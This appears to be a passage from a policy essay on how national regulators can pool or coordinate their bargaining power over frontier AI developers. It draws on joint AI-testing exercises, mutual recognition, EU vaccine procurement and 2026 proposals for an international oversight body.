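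The network has published three joint exercises. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first, in November 2024, in which members tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on two software platforms and recorded their settings to see how differences in method changed the results. They did not need a developer's permission because anyone could download the model. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

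The third joint testing exercise concerned AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States belongs to the network but is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can do. The guidance doesn't commit members to demand anything from developers, which probably helps explain why the network has lasted. It has little direct effect on bargaining, but countries need comparable methods to rely on each other's tests.

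### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, regulators agree in advance to accept each other's tests, so a developer can pass once instead of separately for each regulator. The American and European medicines authorities do this for factory inspections. They spent about five years assessing each other's inspectors, and since July 2019 the American authority has recognised inspectors from every EU member state for human medicines. The risk of losing this recognition gives each authority a reason to maintain its standards.

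A developer allowed to choose its tester may choose the easiest one. If one institute would catch a serious flaw 80% of the time and another only 50%, the developer prefers the second, and every country then relies on the weaker test. One missed problem can spread widely. For example, until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone across the EU, using a certificate from a single German body, TÜV Rheinland, which had checked the company's quality system without detecting the fraud.

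Regulators could reduce this danger by assigning the tester themselves. They could also let any member repeat a test it doubts, though developers would then save less time and have less reason to accept the arrangement.

### Most-favoured-party clauses

A most-favoured-party clause lets regulators negotiate separately but gives each a claim to any better terms that another gets later. In the earlier splitting example, the clause would work like the equal-treatment rule, because the developer would have to pay two bonuses of 5 to save 8.

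The clause only just works with these numbers. The first regulator would have signed for any bonus above 4, and two such bonuses cost barely more than 8. If that regulator were only 90% sure that the other would hold out, holding out would be worth 5.4 to it. A bonus of 3.5, added to the 2 it gets from weak terms, would then persuade it to sign. Two of those bonuses cost 7, so the developer would gain 1 by offering them. The clause therefore gives much more protection to regulators that already trust each other than to those that don't.

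A clause entitling every regulator to the best terms any of them gets can also make a developer less generous. Thomas Cooper showed in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion* (1986) that companies which promise every customer their best price compete less, because they must extend any discount to the other customers too. Suppose one regulator wants the developer's engineers to spend a month helping its staff, which would cost the developer 2 units. If five other regulators could then claim the same help, the total would be 12, and the developer would probably refuse. A safeguard built into the model costs the same however many regulators are entitled to it, so the clause discourages local favours more than shared protections.

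The American states that settled first with the tobacco companies could use such clauses because the settlements were public and mostly in dollars. AI deals are harder to compare. A regulator would have to find out that another regulator had received early access to a model, and then persuade an arbitrator that this was better than the data centre it had been promised itself. A developer also couldn't honour the clause if its home government barred it from giving other regulators the same access. No regulator appears to have announced such a clause in an agreement with a frontier developer.

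### A single authority in the EU

The EU has gone furthest by giving the Commission sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A member state that passed its own safety rules for these models could face a case in the EU's Court of Justice, so EU law discourages states from acting alone. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and their representatives sit on the AI Board, which advises it. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Board adopted new rules under which it will elect its chair for a two-year term.

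Member states also keep control of defence and national security, most public contracts, taxes, building permits and electricity. They have therefore pooled most of what they could threaten a developer with under the AI Act, but few of the incentives they could offer. A developer can still promise one country a data centre and hope that its government will argue in Brussels for lighter enforcement.

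### What the EU got by buying vaccines jointly

The EU's purchase of COVID-19 vaccines is a rare case in which many governments bargained as a group with a few companies while other governments bargained alone. By June 2020, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had formed a buying group and reached an agreement with AstraZeneca. Smaller EU countries feared being left behind, and the Commission took over the negotiations for all 27 member states. A board with a representative from each state supervised the negotiations, and the governments promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers.

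| Buyer | First contract with Pfizer and BioNTech | Reported price per Pfizer dose | People with a first dose of any vaccine by the end of March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | November 2020 | €12 to €15.50 | About 12% |
| Britain | July 2020 | About £15 | About 46% |
| United States | July 2020 | $19.50, or about €16 | About 30% |
| Israel | November 2020 | Over $20 | Nearly 60% |

The prices come largely from leaks. Belgium's budget secretary, Eva De Bleeker, posted a price list on Twitter in December 2020 and soon deleted it. It listed the Pfizer vaccine at €12 and AstraZeneca's at €1.78. Britain reportedly paid about $3 for the AstraZeneca vaccine, and the United States $4. Other reports put the EU's first Pfizer price at €15.50, which would make the discount against the American price very small. The EU also paid more than the United States for Moderna's vaccine, though American taxpayers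 had helped fund its development. The EU's Pfizer price reportedly rose to €19.50 in a later contract.

These prices give some support to the earlier bargaining model, in which joint buyers do better when the supplier has limited capacity, as vaccine factories did in 2020. But the money saved was small compared with the cost of delay. A discount of €4 on 300 million doses would save €1.2 billion. The EU's economy produces about €250 billion a week, so a delay that lowered output by 1% for one week would cost about €2.5 billion.

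The EU also refused to exempt manufacturers from liability. American law protected them from almost all lawsuits, and Britain gave them broad protection too. In the EU the companies remained liable under the ordinary law on defective products, but member states agreed to cover many of the resulting costs. The difference therefore affected patients' legal rights more than what the companies were likely to pay.

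By the end of 2021 the European Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The European Court of Auditors' report *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) found that the Commission had secured enough vaccines from a range of suppliers, but had started procurement later than Britain and the United States. Most of its contracts had no specific provisions for supply disruptions, so it had little leverage when AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses expected in the first quarter of 2021. Contracts signed in 2021 had stronger terms on delivery.

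Joint buying was only one cause of the slow start. Britain had invested early in AstraZeneca's production, approved vaccines sooner and left longer gaps between doses so that more people could get a first one. Israel signed with Pfizer within days of the EU but paid more and shared data on the vaccine's effects. The comparison also leaves out the smaller EU countries, some of which might have waited months longer on their own while manufacturers supplied Germany and France.

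The promise not to negotiate separately did not hold completely. Germany reportedly arranged 30 million extra doses with BioNTech, a German company. The joint scheme still survived, probably because every country was getting most of its vaccines through it.

A slow joint negotiation would similarly hurt regulators that need access to a hacking model. It would hurt regulators less in talks over safeguards before a release, when the developer is usually in more of a hurry.

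### Plans for a global body

In September 2026, two proposals for a new international body appeared within days of each other. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a technology body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with the G7 and said this "technology stability board" would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

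Norway and Finland launched the other proposal on 21 September, as world leaders met at the UN. Its text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has signatories from 20 countries, plus the Commission's president. They want mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't define those thresholds, create an agency or make any test compulsory.

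The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Canada had not set up its board by early December. On 3 December, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said Canada wanted to establish it "very quickly". When reporters asked whether it was confirmed, he did not answer directly and said Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News (2026).

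The two bodies that the politicians have chosen as models depend heavily on national governments. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and makes recommendations, which its members put into effect through their own laws. It doesn't inspect banks, so a board that tested AI models itself would need powers the FSB lacks. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, prefers a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency sends inspectors, but under agreements with the countries they visit. The United States helped to found both bodies.

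Britain is pursuing a third plan through the G20, which includes the United States and China. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He will need American and Chinese approval, according to a Politico analysis relayed in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The compact could bind the countries that matter most, but either could weaken or block it.

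### What a body without the United States could enforce

A group of countries can still control access to its own markets. Suppose a safeguard in training would cost a developer 15, and eight countries outside the United States are each worth 5 to it. None could get the safeguard alone, because the developer would rather lose 5 than pay 15. Together they are worth 40, so the developer would accept if it believed all eight would otherwise exclude it.

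If the US government threatened to punish the developer for complying, and the punishment would cost 30, complying would cost 45 in total and the developer would give up the eight markets. Even without such a threat, the group could not override American export controls on restricted models, or inspect models used only inside a Californian company without the company's consent.

A coalition of countries could require tests of the models that its members' hospitals and banks buy, share the results, and fine developers that sell in member countries without following its rules. Some members also control things that developers need. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines required to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Threatening to withhold these products would put far more pressure on developers than a fine,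 but it would hurt ASML and its suppliers and invite American retaliation.

The United States also has arrangements with many of the same countries. On 15 November, Australia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and six others signed a US-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Those three had also signed the UN statement in September. Nothing suggests that Washington asked them to drop it. But a country that relies on American help with chips and infrastructure could put that help at risk by joining a later demand that Washington opposes, and Washington could use this to split the group, as a developer might.

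Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the November US elections, expecting a weaker president and a more sympathetic Congress. Congress could pass a law giving foreign testers access, but Trump could veto it.

### The case for staying separate

Joint bodies are often slow, while Indonesia, acting alone, blocked Grok within about two weeks. Regulators that pool their power can keep some of that speed by letting a member act alone for a short time. The GDPR, for example, lets a national authority take urgent measures lasting up to three months without waiting for its European counterparts to agree.

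A common position may also be weak. If three countries want two, five and eight weeks of testing and each has a veto, they will probably ask for two. The Paris Declaration may be an example. Its signatories, which include companies as well as governments, promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", whereas the UN statement calls for mandatory tests. But the UN signatories gave up little by using stronger words, because nobody had to carry them out. With majority voting, the three countries would ask for five weeks, and if the joint terms were only a minimum, the strictest country could still ask for eight. But a developer will concede less for a common standard if it expects individual members to demand more afterwards.

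Pooling also raises the risk of capture, because a company would have to win over only one office. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing a regulator's work can help when officials might secretly favour the company, because each official then knows less and has less to offer it. The vaccine purchases raised a related concern. The Commission's president personally joined early talks on the largest Pfizer contract, for up to 1.8 billion doses, and the auditors asked for records of those talks but received none. A pool can negotiate together while several national institutes run the tests and publish their own findings, so that no single office controls the information.

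Separate regulators can also try different rules and learn from the results. Illinois now requires annual audits of frontier developers and California doesn't, so other governments will be able to see whether audits uncover anything useful. A joint body that imposed one method everywhere would lose this comparison. It would lose much less if it set only minimum requirements and collected the results, since regulators can learn from each other's experiments only if they measure the same things.

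The last objection is that divided authority can help in negotiations, since it limits a negotiator's freedom to back down. Robert Putnam developed Schelling's idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described international negotiation as a game on two levels, because a government has to reach a deal abroad that its parliament, ministries and voters will accept at home. He called the set of acceptable deals the "win-set". A government with a small win-set may get more concessions from the other side, but it is also more likely to end up with no agreement.

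Suppose a market is worth 10 to a developer, and a regulator free to settle would get terms worth 5. If the regulator's parliament will reject anything below 7, the developer does better to accept 7 and keep 3 than to get nothing. If the parliament insists on 11, there is no deal. The talks also fail if the developer's home government lets it concede no more than 6 while the parliament demands at least 7, even though there were 10 units to share.

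By this argument, a central authority with full power to settle gives up a useful excuse. But regulators don't have to give it that power. If every member must approve the result, the joint negotiator can point to more vetoes than any single country could. In *What Single Voice?* (2000), a study of trade talks between the EU and the United States, Sophie Meunier found that such constraints help the EU when it is defending existing rules and hurt it when it wants change. Applied to AI, her finding suggests that needing members' approval would strengthen the Commission when a developer wants it to relax the AI Act, but would hinder ENISA when it needs access to a new model.
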